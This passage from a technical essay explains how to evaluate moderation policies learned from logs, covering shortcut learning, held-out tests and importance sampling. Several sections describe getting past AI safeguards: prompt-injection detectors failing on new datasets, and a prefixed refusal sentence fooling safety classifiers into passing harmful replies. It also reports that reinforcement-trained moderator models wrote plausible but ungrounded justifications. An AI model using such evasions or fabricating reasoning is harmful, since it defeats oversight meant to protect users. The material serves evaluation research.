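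The problem is still open seven years on. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, describes causal confusion as a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. Each known case has needed either its own fix or an expert to consult during use, which is expensive. Researchers also disagree about the cause, and some earlier work attributes the failures to a feedback-driven shift in the situations a policy meets, not to confusion about causes. This dispute probably matters less for evaluating a moderation policy than another point from the 2026 paper. When the input already contains the right answer, copying it solves the imitation problem exactly, so more data will not remove the shortcut. In additional threads with notes attached, the notes would still predict interventions perfectly.

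### How well offline scores predicted driving

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) also examines how far offline scores can be trusted. Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 driving models and compared each model's steering error on recorded expert driving with the share of trips it completed in CARLA, a driving simulator. Among the better half of the models, the absolute correlation was only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. Two models had similar errors, but one finished most of its trips and the other crashed on every one.

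The correlation rose substantially, to 0.77, when Codevilla and colleagues tested the models on views from side-facing cameras, which show the road from the angle of a car pointing the wrong way. Good driving requires recovering from mistakes, and recordings of experts contain few of them.

Later work has mostly confirmed this. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) used longer routes and more measures of driving quality, and found an even weaker link. Giving extra weight to errors made when the model was uncertain improved the correlation by more than 13%. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven systems and found no significant correlation between distance from the expert's path and simulated driving quality.

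The same study found a much better offline measure. The improvement came from scoring the consequences of a planned path instead of its resemblance to the expert's. The measure checks whether the path would cause a collision, leave the road or fail to make progress, and its correlation with driving quality across eight systems was 0.90. Eight is a small sample, and the ranking still had errors. The system with the best safety scores ranked third offline but fifth in the simulator, which penalises driving too slowly.

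These numbers don't transfer directly to moderation. A car makes many decisions per trip, and each small error changes the situations it faces next. Errors don't compound this way on a forum with one decision per thread, so the gap between agreement and results may be smaller there. It can still be large, as the forum's note-reading policy shows.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) shows why a policy's success in a fair test doesn't mean that its reward was a good one, even if the developer based the reward on outcomes instead of matching labels.

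In one study, researchers trained offline reinforcement learning algorithms on standard sets of recorded behaviour, but replaced the rewards with wrong ones: all zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards with their signs flipped. One task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward without falling. Policies trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than the policies that produced the data, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true rewards. The effect appeared with five algorithms and dozens of datasets.

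Li and colleagues trace it to two causes. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning that they penalise actions whose consequences the data don't show. In effect, whatever reward $\tilde r$ a pessimistic algorithm receives, it solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying in situations that the log covers}$$

The other cause is a helpful bias in the data. Recordings often stop when something goes wrong, so the long ones tend to show good behaviour. An algorithm that tries to stay within what the data covers then behaves well, even if its reward is meaningless.

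A variation on the forum shows how this could mislead a moderation team. If moderators had intervened in every heated thread and in no calm one, the log would contain only one action for each kind of thread. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm would stick to those actions under any reward. Its policy would leave 885 hostile threads, fewer than the 1,052 in the original log, even if a developer had accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. The original log contains both actions for both kinds of thread, so an algorithm trained on it with the flipped reward would choose the worse action each time. It would never intervene, leaving 1,305 hostile threads. This fits a more general finding in the paper, that broader data can make offline learning more sensitive to a bad reward.

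A practical check is to train the same algorithm on deliberately wrong rewards as well. If a zero reward produces a policy that is nearly as good, the designed reward contributed little to the result. This check takes little extra work, but comparing the policies still requires a trustworthy way of scoring them. Agreement with the log is unsuitable because pessimism keeps a policy close to the log, which by itself tends to raise agreement.

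These experiments used simulated robots, and it isn't obvious that moderation logs have the same helpful bias. Li and colleagues warn that the bias can also work against what the user wants, in which case learning fails even with the right reward. For example, if moderators lock threads to stop fights and the algorithm treats an early ending as bad, it might learn to avoid locking.

### Meta's experiments with reinforcement learning

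Liu and colleagues' study of language-model moderators at Meta, in which the simplest reward led to increasingly short reasoning, shows what reinforcement learning can still contribute when the task is classification. The study covers three tasks built from production data. In each, the model reads a rule and an item, such as an account with its biography and recent posts, writes out its reasoning and decides whether the item breaks the rule. The model makes only one decision per item, so the argument above applies exactly, and the average reward is accuracy if the reward depends only on the final label.

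The labels, however, were better than those in a typical moderation log. Policy staff label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend about two months training expert reviewers, whose labels often go through several rounds of correction. This process avoids some of the artifacts that come from copying past enforcement, but it is slow and expensive, so a method that needs fewer labels is valuable.

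With a few hundred examples, reinforcement learning often matched or beat supervised training on tens of thousands. One experiment used only the 61 of 677 examples on which the untrained model gave different answers when asked repeatedly. Training on those 61 gave an F1 score of 0.88, against 0.87 for the full set. Overall, the study reports an advantage in data efficiency of up to 100-fold. These results are consistent with the reduction to classification, which concerns what the model is rewarded for, not how quickly it learns.

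On one task, the share of single answers that were correct rose from 72% after supervised training to 82% after further training with reinforcement learning. Much of the gain seems to come from the model choosing more reliably among answers it could already produce.

The shortcuts appeared in the written reasoning. As the reasoning got shorter, the measured rate of false statements fell, but mainly because shorter texts contain fewer statements to get wrong. Models without prior supervised training increasingly ignored their instructions, while those with it kept to the required structure but wrote plausible arguments for the expected label that were not always grounded in the rule. A reward for matching the label can't discourage this, since a correct label gets the same reward whatever reasoning precedes it.

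To address this, the team combined four equally weighted rewards, for the correct label, the right format, a suitable length, and reasoning that applies the rule properly. The reward for reasoning came from a language model or human annotations. On one task, F1 was 0.49 (confidence interval 0.41 to 0.58) with only the label and format rewards and 0.61 (0.51 to 0.71) with all four, though the intervals overlap. All the study's results come from labelled test items.

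### How other studies scored their policies

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, has produced two similar systems. *BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to moderate advertisements. The model earns 1 point for naming both the right scenario and the right type of violation, half a point for the scenario alone, and further rewards for its format and reasoning. The evaluation measures label accuracy, and another language model grades the reasoning for consistency. During training, the model that judges the reasoning is also given the correct label, so it could reward reasoning that was made to fit the label and isn't grounded in the rule. Meta's team was trying to suppress this same habit.

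Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM as Policy*, tested a video moderation system on live users. Offline, it classified 92.4% of 1,000 videos correctly. That figure should be read with care, because the test includes only videos on which the annotators agreed. The harmless videos also came from a queue of high-quality content with almost no dislikes, while the harmful candidates came from videos with many reports, dislikes or negative comments. The model reads user comments, so it may partly be detecting how a video entered the dataset.

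In the live test, the system judged videos that already had more than five reports, and the platform stopped promoting those it found in violation. The rate of user reports fell by 24% in one part of the service and 19% in another, with almost no change in the number of daily users. Comments exist by the time a video has five reports, so the system could legitimately read them here, but not when judging a newly uploaded video. The result is much stronger evidence than the offline accuracy, but it doesn't measure wrongful removals, because hiding a heavily reported video reduces reports whether or not the video broke a rule.

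Outside moderation, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) trained a chatbot on logged conversations and then had 80 people talk to it and rate it (*Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*).

| Study | What the policy decides | What it learns from | How it was scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Whether an item breaks a rule | Expert labels, plus rewards for format, length and reasoning | Labelled items |
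| Yang and colleagues | Which violation an advertisement contains | Labels, plus rewards for format and reasoning | Labelled videos and a language model's grades |
| Lu and colleagues | Whether a video breaks the rules | Labels, later updated using user feedback | Labelled videos, then a live test |
| Tsirmpas and colleagues | Whether a facilitator would speak next | Facilitators' actual interventions | Agreement with facilitators |
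| Tessa and colleagues | Which of several interventions to use | Feedback from a simulated platform | Simulation |
| Jaques and colleagues | What a chatbot says | Human feedback on logged conversations | Ratings from 80 live users |

### When agreement is a sensible target

Agreement with moderators is a reasonable goal if they were consistent and usually right. It can even guarantee a minimum level of performance. Suppose each thread involves one decision and the reward lies between 0 and 1. A policy can then lose reward relative to the moderators only on threads where it acts differently, and at most 1 on each. If $d$ is the share of threads on which they differ,

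$$V(\text{moderators}) - V(\pi) \le d$$

On the forum, a policy of never intervening differs from the moderators in 10% of threads and lowers the value by about 0.025, well within the limit. A policy that truly agreed with good moderators 99% of the time could be at most 0.01 worse than they are. That may be enough for a platform handling cases such as routine spam, where moderators rarely disagree.

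The guarantee depends on agreement in live use, where the note-reading policy had $d = 0.1$ despite having $d = 0$ in the log. The guarantee also weakens over long conversations, because one wrong action can lead to a thread unlike any in the log. If a policy errs on 1% of comments at each position in logged ten-comment threads, it makes an expected 0.1 errors per thread in a replay. In live use, an error at comment $t$ could lead to errors on all later comments, so the worst-case expected loss is $0.01 \times (10 + 9 + \dots + 1) = 0.55$ out of a possible 10.

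Li and colleagues offer some further support for imitation. If the best possible policy produced the log, a learned policy should stay close to the log, and even a wrong reward does no harm. But finding out whether the moderators were that good requires a separate audit of the labels.

Tsirmpas and colleagues argue openly for imitation. They assume that people are generally competent at facilitation, so a competent automated facilitator should roughly replicate what they do. In their survey, most experts gave the same answer when a discussion was secretly repeated. But the experts differed from one another, partly because they seemed to focus on different parts of a discussion. In one excerpt, half wanted to encourage the polite opening comments and half wanted to restrain the growing hostility. The experts were also more confident about staying out than about stepping in, and the trained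 classifiers were likewise better at predicting when facilitators would stay silent. Agreement with human facilitators is therefore probably a good target for the many threads that need no action. In contested threads, a policy that matches one consistent expert will disagree with another.

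## Tests that expose shortcuts in a trained moderation model

Held-out cases from the training log share its artifacts, so to test whether a policy relies on one, a developer has to change something, such as the input fields, the data split, or the wording of individual posts.

Researchers call the underlying problem shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that succeed on benchmark data but fail when conditions change. A bigger model doesn't help if the data can't separate the shortcut from the intended rule. Verma makes this argument about the fake-news collection in which every genuine article came from Reuters. No publisher in it has both true and false articles, so a rule based on house style can score as well as one based on truth, and training favours whichever is easier to learn.

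Few researchers have published tests of this kind on moderation logs. Much of the evidence comes by analogy from fake-news detection and from safety classifiers, which screen what people ask AI chatbots and what the chatbots reply.

### Deleting fields and shuffling labels

The easiest check is to delete every field that staff or software could have filled in after the decision, then retrain the policy and score it again. On the hypothetical forum, retraining without moderators' notes might lower agreement from 100% to 93%, the score a policy gets by intervening only in heated threads. A large drop shows that the old score depended on the deleted fields. If the score doesn't drop, the policy may still be using a shortcut, because the text can contain traces of the decision, such as the placeholder for a removed comment.

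Another check is to shuffle the labels at random and rerun everything, from data preparation to scoring. The policy should then do no better than chance, because shuffling leaves nothing to learn. Verma did this with the fake-news collection, and the classifier's AUC was 0.497. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A higher figure would have pointed to a mistake in the procedure, such as copying rare cases before the split so that the same case lands in both training and test data.

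On a moderation log, AUC is a better measure than agreement for this check, because a policy that never acts would still match 90% of the forum's labels after shuffling, and that could be mistaken for a leak.

Shuffling can't reveal an artifact in the labels, because it breaks the artifact's link to the label along with every other link. Verma's procedure passed the check even though a single field in the collection was enough to determine the label.

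### Training on inputs that should not be enough

In another test, the developer trains a model on only a part of the input that shouldn't contain the answer. If the model does well anyway, the data contain a shortcut.

The idea of exposing shortcuts by training a model on only part of the input comes from research on natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, two teams, led by Gururangan and by Poliak, trained models on the second sentence alone. The task should have been impossible without the first sentence, but the models did much better than chance because the people who wrote the sentences had left clues in them. In one large collection, for example, "never" is a sign of contradiction.

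Verma gave a classifier only the subject category of each article, a vocabulary of nine words, and it scored an F1 of 1.000. A classifier that saw only headlines scored 0.927, compared with 0.981 for the headline and body together. The category result is conclusive evidence of a shortcut, since a category like "world news" doesn't indicate whether an article is true. The headline result is harder to interpret because a headline may contain some real evidence.

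Verma also trained on 543 articles, 2% of the training data, and still reached 0.933. That suggests the signal is easy to learn, but some tasks are easy without artifacts. A spam filter, for example, might learn from a few hundred messages without relying on any.

A developer could train separate models on the community's name, the time of posting, the length of the thread, or the earlier comments without the one under review. If a model on the forum reached 97% accuracy from thread length alone, well above the 90% it would get by never acting, this would show that a model can predict the logged decisions without reading any comments.

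A high score from a model trained only on thread length shows that the full policy could use thread length, but not that it does. Low scores for each field alone don't rule out a shortcut, because two fields that predict the label poorly on their own can determine it together.

### Holding out periods, communities and datasets

Most developers split their data into training and test sets at random. If they instead test on a whole period or community held out of training, artifacts specific to the training cases no longer help the model.

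Verma compared three ways of splitting the fake-news collection. The topic split used some subject categories for training and others for testing, and the time split used earlier articles for training and later ones for testing. The models were a simple linear classifier and DistilBERT, a small language model. Average precision measures how well a model ranks fake articles above genuine ones, while F1 depends on the cut-off the model uses to label an article fake.

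| Split | Linear: average precision | Linear: F1 | DistilBERT: average precision | DistilBERT: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.9995 | 0.991 | 1.0000 | 0.999 |
| Time | 0.996 | 0.977 | 0.9999 | 0.992 |
| Topic | 0.948 | 0.807 | 0.871 | 0.259 |

The time split barely changed the results, because the publishers kept their house styles from one year to the next. The topic split lowered F1 much more. Part of that drop came from class balance, since fake articles made up 46% of the random test set but only 12% of the topic test set. After Verma restored the original balance, the linear classifier's F1 recovered to 0.943, but DistilBERT's reached only 0.689. The time split's test set also had about 11% fake articles, so class balance can't explain the difference between the last two rows.

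DistilBERT was the better model on a random split but the worse one on new topics, where it labelled almost everything fake. Its F1 of 0.9995 on validation data, which came from the training topics, gave no sign of this failure. Four more training runs gave similar results. Developers often choose between models by their validation scores, which here would have meant choosing DistilBERT.

A time split is worthwhile for a moderation log because a live policy is always applied to posts newer than its training data. But some artifacts, such as the moderators' notes, predict the label equally well in both periods, so the split won't expose a model that relies on them.

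A community split removes clues that come from one team's habits or one group of users. It too would miss a policy's reliance on the notes if moderators in every community wrote them. A policy may also do worse on a new community because the rules there are different, so the developer needs to read some of the errors before blaming a shortcut.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to trick an AI system into ignoring its instructions. The classifiers apply logistic regression to a language model's internal activations as it processes a prompt. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets and merged two of the datasets, leaving 17. Fomin then trained on 16 datasets and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each of the 17.

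The classifier's AUC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset appears in both training and test data, but 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. Its chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Classifiers built on three other language models lost between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points of AUC.

Results varied widely around the average. Accuracy fell by 25 points on one dataset and by 1 point on another. The classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of one collection of attacks on AI agents, while the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. A good cross-validation score therefore gave little indication of how well a classifier would do on any particular new source.

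Fomin also trained a model to guess which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset was often enough to know the label. This can't fully explain the gap in accuracy, though, because the gap was even larger, at 12.5 points, among five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

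It is less clear that shortcuts caused the drop, and Fomin doesn't claim that they did. Disabling 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carried the same information. A held-out dataset may also contain a kind of attack that was absent from the classifier's training data, and the classifier could fail on it without relying on a shortcut. The overall AUC also compares scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, whose scales may differ.

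Whatever the cause, the lower figure is the better estimate of performance on a new source. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, so none came close to fixing the problem.

### Adding or removing a suspected cue

A developer who suspects that a policy uses a particular cue as a shortcut can test this by editing posts to change the cue but nothing that determines the right answer. If the policy's decision changes, the policy depends on the cue.

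Garg and colleagues proposed a version of this test in 2019 to measure fairness. *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (2024) describes the method as swapping terms for a sensitive attribute, such as one religion for another, and measuring how much the model's score changes. The paper uses a similar measure for safety classifiers.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, tested a cue they had found in the training data for safety classifiers. In one widely used collection of chatbot replies, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful". A classifier trained on these examples could learn that a refusal makes a reply safe, even though a chatbot can say that it won't help and then help anyway.

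To test this, they added a sentence of refusal to the start of replies with known harmful content, leaving that content in place. They tried three such sentences on each reply and, as a control, three sentences that weren't refusals, including one about Paris being the capital of France. The table shows how many of 282 harmful replies had their label change from "harmful" to "unharmful" with at least one of the three sentences.

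| Classifier | With a refusal | With a control sentence |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard caught only 67% of the harmful replies to begin with, so a refusal made it miss more than half of those it would otherwise have caught. The control showed that almost any extra sentence had the effect in the fourth row (5.6%), which would otherwise look like a mild form of the same shortcut.

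The first three classifiers learned from data with the lopsided labels. The last two learned from a collection with more varied examples of safe replies, which probably explains the difference, although the classifiers differ in other ways too. Four more classifiers, whose training data aren't public, also showed the effect. Some of the classifiers also label whether a reply is a refusal. In many cases, they changed a reply's label to "unharmful" but still didn't label it a refusal, so the shortcut isn't simply a mistake about what a refusal is.

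A moderation log could easily contain something similar. If users who apologise rarely have their comments removed, a policy might learn to let through an insult that comes with an apology. But an apology can also be a legitimate reason for leniency, so the developer has to decide before running the test whether the moderation rules give apologies any weight. Otherwise, a changed decision could reflect either a shortcut or good judgement.

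Counting only changed decisions can also miss a shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) trained image classifiers on pictures with eight artificial cues that pointed to the same answer. Editing one cue rarely changed the answer because the other seven still supported it. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test that measured the change in the classifier's score found all eight.

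### Searching for cues that nobody suspects

Testers can only edit cues they have already thought of. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues. Its system first shows a language model batches of training examples without their labels and asks it for surface patterns. Each pattern must be a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for more than three question marks. The system then runs the code on labelled training examples and keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

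A link in the data doesn't prove that a trained model uses the pattern. The system therefore looks at examples that have the pattern but not the label it usually goes with. If the model predicts that label unusually often there, another language model rewrites some examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. A third model checks the result. For an original text $x$, an edited text $x'$ and the label $y$ that usually accompanies the pattern, the effect is

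$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x)$$

A clearly negative average means that removing the pattern made the model less likely to predict the label, so the model was relying on the pattern.

The search produced ten patterns for natural language inference. The language models BERT and RoBERTa relied on nine and six of them, respectively. Neither relied on a pattern that raised the odds of its label tenfold in the data. Statistics about a log can therefore suggest shortcuts, but they can't show which ones a given policy has learned.

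Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a control on film reviews, where words like "wonderful" are strongly linked to the label because they express the opinion that the label records. The test should find no shortcuts there, and it flagged none of the 13 patterns common enough to test.

The result closest to moderation comes from the news comments in Civil Comments. Six of the ten patterns involved words for demographic groups, and others included derogatory language and frequent use of "you". Tests in which the system could remove several patterns at once showed that both models relied on all ten. Tests that removed one pattern at a time showed that BERT relied on nine. A policy that relied on these patterns would tend to flag a harmless comment because it mentions a religion.

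Derogatory language is a more surprising entry on a list of shortcuts, since insults are often what makes a comment toxic. The result could still be a useful warning, because it suggests that the models would be less sure about an equally toxic comment without insulting words.

That reading depends on whether the edited comments stayed toxic. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept their original label. The search also can't find anything that a short piece of code can't express, including topic and writing style, so it would have missed the publishers' house styles in the fake-news collection.

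### Rewriting only the violating words

A policy that doesn't rely on the cues can pass every test so far, even if it doesn't respond to the violation either. To test for this, the developer rewrites only the words that break the rule and checks that the decision changes.

Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Disarming Strategic Text*, built a pipeline at Microsoft that automatically rewrites violating text so that it complies with the policy. Several language models must first agree on which words violate the policy. A model then rewrites those words, and a further check keeps only the rewrites that change the label. If a rude comment about an election becomes polite, the politicians' names and the topic stay the same, so a classifier that learned to associate politics with abuse will still flag it.

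| Edit | Right answer | Policy that responds to the violation | Policy that relies on the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue, keep the violation | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes |
| Remove the violation, keep the cue | Changes | Changes | Stays the same |

Meisheri and colleagues used the rewrites as extra training data. This raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure similar to average precision, by up to 6.3 points on advertisements and toxic comments. The benefit peaked at a proportion of rewrites that differed between tasks.

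The same pairs would also make a good test set if the developer kept them out of training. The label check is the weak point, because if the models that approve rewrites share the tested policy's shortcut, they may reject exactly the rewrites that would have exposed it. For example, a checker that also associates politics with abuse might still label the polite comment a violation and discard it. People should therefore read a sample of the rejected rewrites as well as the accepted ones.

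### When the model is right and the label is wrong

All of these tests are meant to find policies that score too high. A policy can also score too low because a moderator made a mistake or the rules allowed more than one decision.

In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who work at Reddit, used a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to audit more than 193,000 Reddit moderation decisions that a model had made offline. The auditor received the post, the site-wide and community rules, relevant precedents and the proposed decision to approve or remove. It had to name the rule that applied and state whether the opposite decision could also be justified. It then classified the decision as clearly supported by a rule, plausibly supported where the rules are ambiguous, or indefensible. The paper's Defensibility Index is the share of decisions in the first two groups.

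The figures below come from a random sample of 26,902 decisions and a sample of 19,899 with more contested cases.

| Measure | Random sample | Contested sample |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against moderators' decisions | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Decisions the auditor found defensible | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Defensible share of posts the model approved but moderators removed | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Model and moderator agreed, but no rule supported them | about 6% | 5.8% |

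If the auditor is right, four out of five apparent misses were reasonable readings of the written rules. The last row covers the opposite case, where the model may have copied a moderator's mistake and been scored as correct.

The study presents the gaps between the first two rows, 46.6 and 33 points, as its main result. But F1 ignores posts that both the model and the moderator approved, whereas the Defensibility Index counts them. In the contested sample, the model and the moderators disagreed on 6,760 of 19,899 decisions, so they agreed on 66%. Using that agreement rate instead of F1 reduces the gap from 33 points to 21, which is still large.

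The more serious question is whether one language model can judge another. O'Herlihy and Català argue that an auditor biased towards the model's decisions would have produced a low Defensibility Index. This seems backwards, because an auditor that tends to agree with the model would find more of its decisions defensible.

Their experiment with rules from AskReddit, a large question-and-answer community, is better evidence. The auditor evaluated the same 37,286 decisions with three versions of the rules: titles only, titles with short descriptions, and the full text with examples and exceptions. The share of decisions it labeled ambiguous fell from 18.2% to 8.8% and then to 7.4%, so the auditor was responding to the rules as well as the posts. This doesn't show that its verdicts were correct, and the share it labeled defensible barely changed, from 97.4% to 98.1%.

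People checked only 30 cases. The 121 respondents' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's signal, and with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. The auditor was also inconsistent on difficult cases. It judged 100 contested decisions 1,000 times each, and for 44 of them it returned "indefensible" in somewhere between 10% and 90% of the runs. (Half of the 100 were there because they had already proved unstable.)

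Approvals are harder to audit than removals because a removal needs a rule that authorises it, while an approval needs only the absence of a violation. If a moderator removes a coded insult and neither the model nor the auditor recognises the code, the auditor will uphold the model's approval. The study's stress test showed this weakness. The auditor's safeguards caught 54 of 77 cases of spurious reasoning designed to fool them. All the missed cases that the study analysed were posts the model had approved and a human had removed, the same kind of disagreement as in the headline result.

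A developer could reduce these risks and still use the method. The auditor could judge the moderator's and the model's decisions on the same post without knowing which was whose. It could also judge a policy that approves everything, since a high score for that policy would show that the index is easy to score well on. People could then judge a random sample of the disagreements, also blind. With 300 of the 6,760, they could estimate the defensible share to within about five percentage points. The auditor may be most useful for sorting disagreements for those reviewers.

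O'Herlihy and Català propose letting the model act alone in communities where at least 90% of its decisions are defensible and at most 15% are ambiguous. This would cover 78.6% of decisions. They report that it would cut indefensible decisions by 64.9%, but the rates they give fall from 5.66% to 2.72%, which is a cut of 52%. Reddit had not deployed the system when the paper came out.

### Repairs that move the problem

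Once a test has exposed a shortcut, the obvious next step is to train it away. Alavi shows why this can make some cases worse. In a simple linear model, each group of similar cases gets a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{real evidence} + \text{shortcuts that help} - \text{shortcuts that mislead}$$

Suppose a policy has to catch threats. It scores a group of threats by adding the weight of each cue that is present and subtracting the weight of each cue that is absent. The threat itself has a weight of 1, swearing has a weight of 3 and the word "you" has a weight of 1.5. The policy gets the group right if the score is above zero. The developer then removes the policy's reliance on swearing.

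| Threatening comment | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing and "you" | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Swearing only | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| "You" only | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Neither | −3.5 | −0.5 |

The policy now catches threats that contain "you" without swearing, but it no longer catches those with swearing and no "you", because the swearing had compensated for the missing "you". The lowest score in the table still improves. Alavi proves that, in the linear model, the accuracy of the worst group never falls as repairs cover more shortcuts, although other groups can get worse.

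Experiments with photographs of birds showed the same pattern. The classifier distinguished water birds from land birds, and both the background and a watermark were misleading in some pictures. Correcting for only the background raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered it from 97.3% to 93.5% where only the watermark was misleading. Correcting for both raised accuracy in the worst group to 98.2%. In the pictures with eight artificial cues, correcting for four of them reduced accuracy by 42 points in groups where only the other four were misleading.

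Mistakes in the edits can undo a repair. When 5% of the edited training pictures showed the wrong kind of bird for their label, worst-group accuracy for the classifier with the repaired background fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. A similar error rate is realistic for text, since 6 of the 100 edits that Ravuru and Srivastava checked had changed the label.

Repairs to text classifiers have had mixed results. Feng and colleagues switched off a small set of internal components in seven safety classifiers, which cut the average share of harmful replies that a refusal could disguise from 16.4% to 3.4%. Performance on unedited replies hardly changed. The repair also worked when the refusal came later in the reply, although they had developed it using only examples with the refusal at the start. But it targeted one known cue, and the results do not cover other cues.

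On Civil Comments, Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's final layer on data balanced across the patterns they had found. Accuracy for the worst-served combination of demographic group and label rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. With a different repair method, their patterns led to fewer false alarms on harmless comments that mentioned demographic groups than a simpler search based on individual words did, but the classifier missed more of the toxic comments that mentioned those groups.

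A developer should rerun all the tests after a repair and report the results for each group separately. A pass rules out only the shortcuts that the tests covered. Alavi derives a statistical guarantee for repaired models, but it applies only to the kinds of edits that the developer tried and had people check. A developer can't extend this guarantee to unknown shortcuts using the log alone, because two explanations can fit the same data but imply that different features will remain reliable.

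It may also be better to cover many possible shortcuts than to search for the best ones to cover. In Alavi's one experiment with language, a model trained on all 12 available kinds of rewrite scored 64.7% on a test designed to defeat shortcuts. Models trained on rewrites selected by the search methods scored between 62.3% and 62.8%, and a model with no repair scored 59.0%.

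## Reweighting the log to estimate an untried policy

A moderation policy that relies on no shortcuts can still leave a forum worse off, because it may recognise hostility correctly but respond to it badly. To know whether the policy would help, a developer needs its value, but the log only records the results of what moderators did. The standard solution is importance sampling, which reweights the logged cases so that together they resemble those the new policy (the target policy) would have produced.

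### Estimating "never intervene"

Suppose the hypothetical forum wants to estimate how often threads would turn hostile if moderators never intervened. The simplest estimate uses only the 9,000 threads that moderators left alone, of which 672 (7.5%) turned hostile. The rate across the whole log is 10.5%, so a developer relying on this comparison alone would conclude that the forum would be better off without moderators.

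The mistake is that heated threads make up 15% of the forum but only 600 of those 9,000 threads, or 6.7%. Under the new policy, all 1,500 heated threads would be on their own, so each of the 600 has to stand for 1,500/600 = 2.5 threads. Each of the 8,400 calm ones has to stand for 8,500/8,400, or about 1.012. The estimated rate of hostility is then

$$\frac{420 \times \frac{1500}{600} + 252 \times \frac{8500}{8400}}{10{,}000} = \frac{1{,}050 + 255}{10{,}000} = 13.05\%$$

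This is the right answer, the 1,305 hostile threads calculated earlier from the true effects.

The same idea works for any policy. Let $\mu(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the logging policy takes action $a$ in context $x$, and let $r(x,a)$ be the average reward that follows. For one decision per thread, the value of the target policy $\pi$ is

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, r(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a \mu(a \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\, r(x,a)$$

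The second expression only multiplies and divides by $\mu$, but it turns the value into an average over actions that the logging policy takes, and the log is a sample of those. The estimate is therefore

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

where $r_i$ is the logged reward and $w_i$ is the importance weight. Moderators left heated threads alone 40% of the time and the target policy always does, so the weight is 1/0.4 = 2.5, as above. Threads with an intervention get a weight of zero.

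Now suppose the log never recorded heat. The developer would see 9,000 threads left alone, of which 672 turned hostile, and 1,000 threads with an intervention, of which 380 did. Every thread left alone would get the same weight, so the estimate would stay at 7.5%. A better formula wouldn't help, because the log doesn't show how the other 1,000 threads would have gone without an intervention. If none of them had turned hostile, the true rate would be 6.7%, and if all of them had, it would be 16.7%.

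### What the method assumes

Recording heat was enough on the forum because only heat influenced both the moderators and the outcome. A real log can omit many such confounders. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021) describes one in hospital records. Its learned policies consistently recommended vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for sepsis patients close to death. Doctors had given these drugs only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. One reason is that families sometimes decide, after talking to the doctor, to stop extraordinary measures, and the training data did not include those decisions. In such data, patients appear to die after the drug is withheld, with no reason recorded for withholding it. Similarly, a moderator who has decided to close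 a thread within the hour may stop issuing warnings, and the log would contain only an unmoderated thread that ended badly.

A developer can also lose a confounder that the log contains by summarising each case too crudely. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the condition of sepsis patients into 100 clusters and learned a treatment policy from the clusters. When they repeated this four times with different random starting points for the clustering, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. Statistics alone can't show whether a summary has kept every confounder, so Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking clinicians whether it leaves out anything important.

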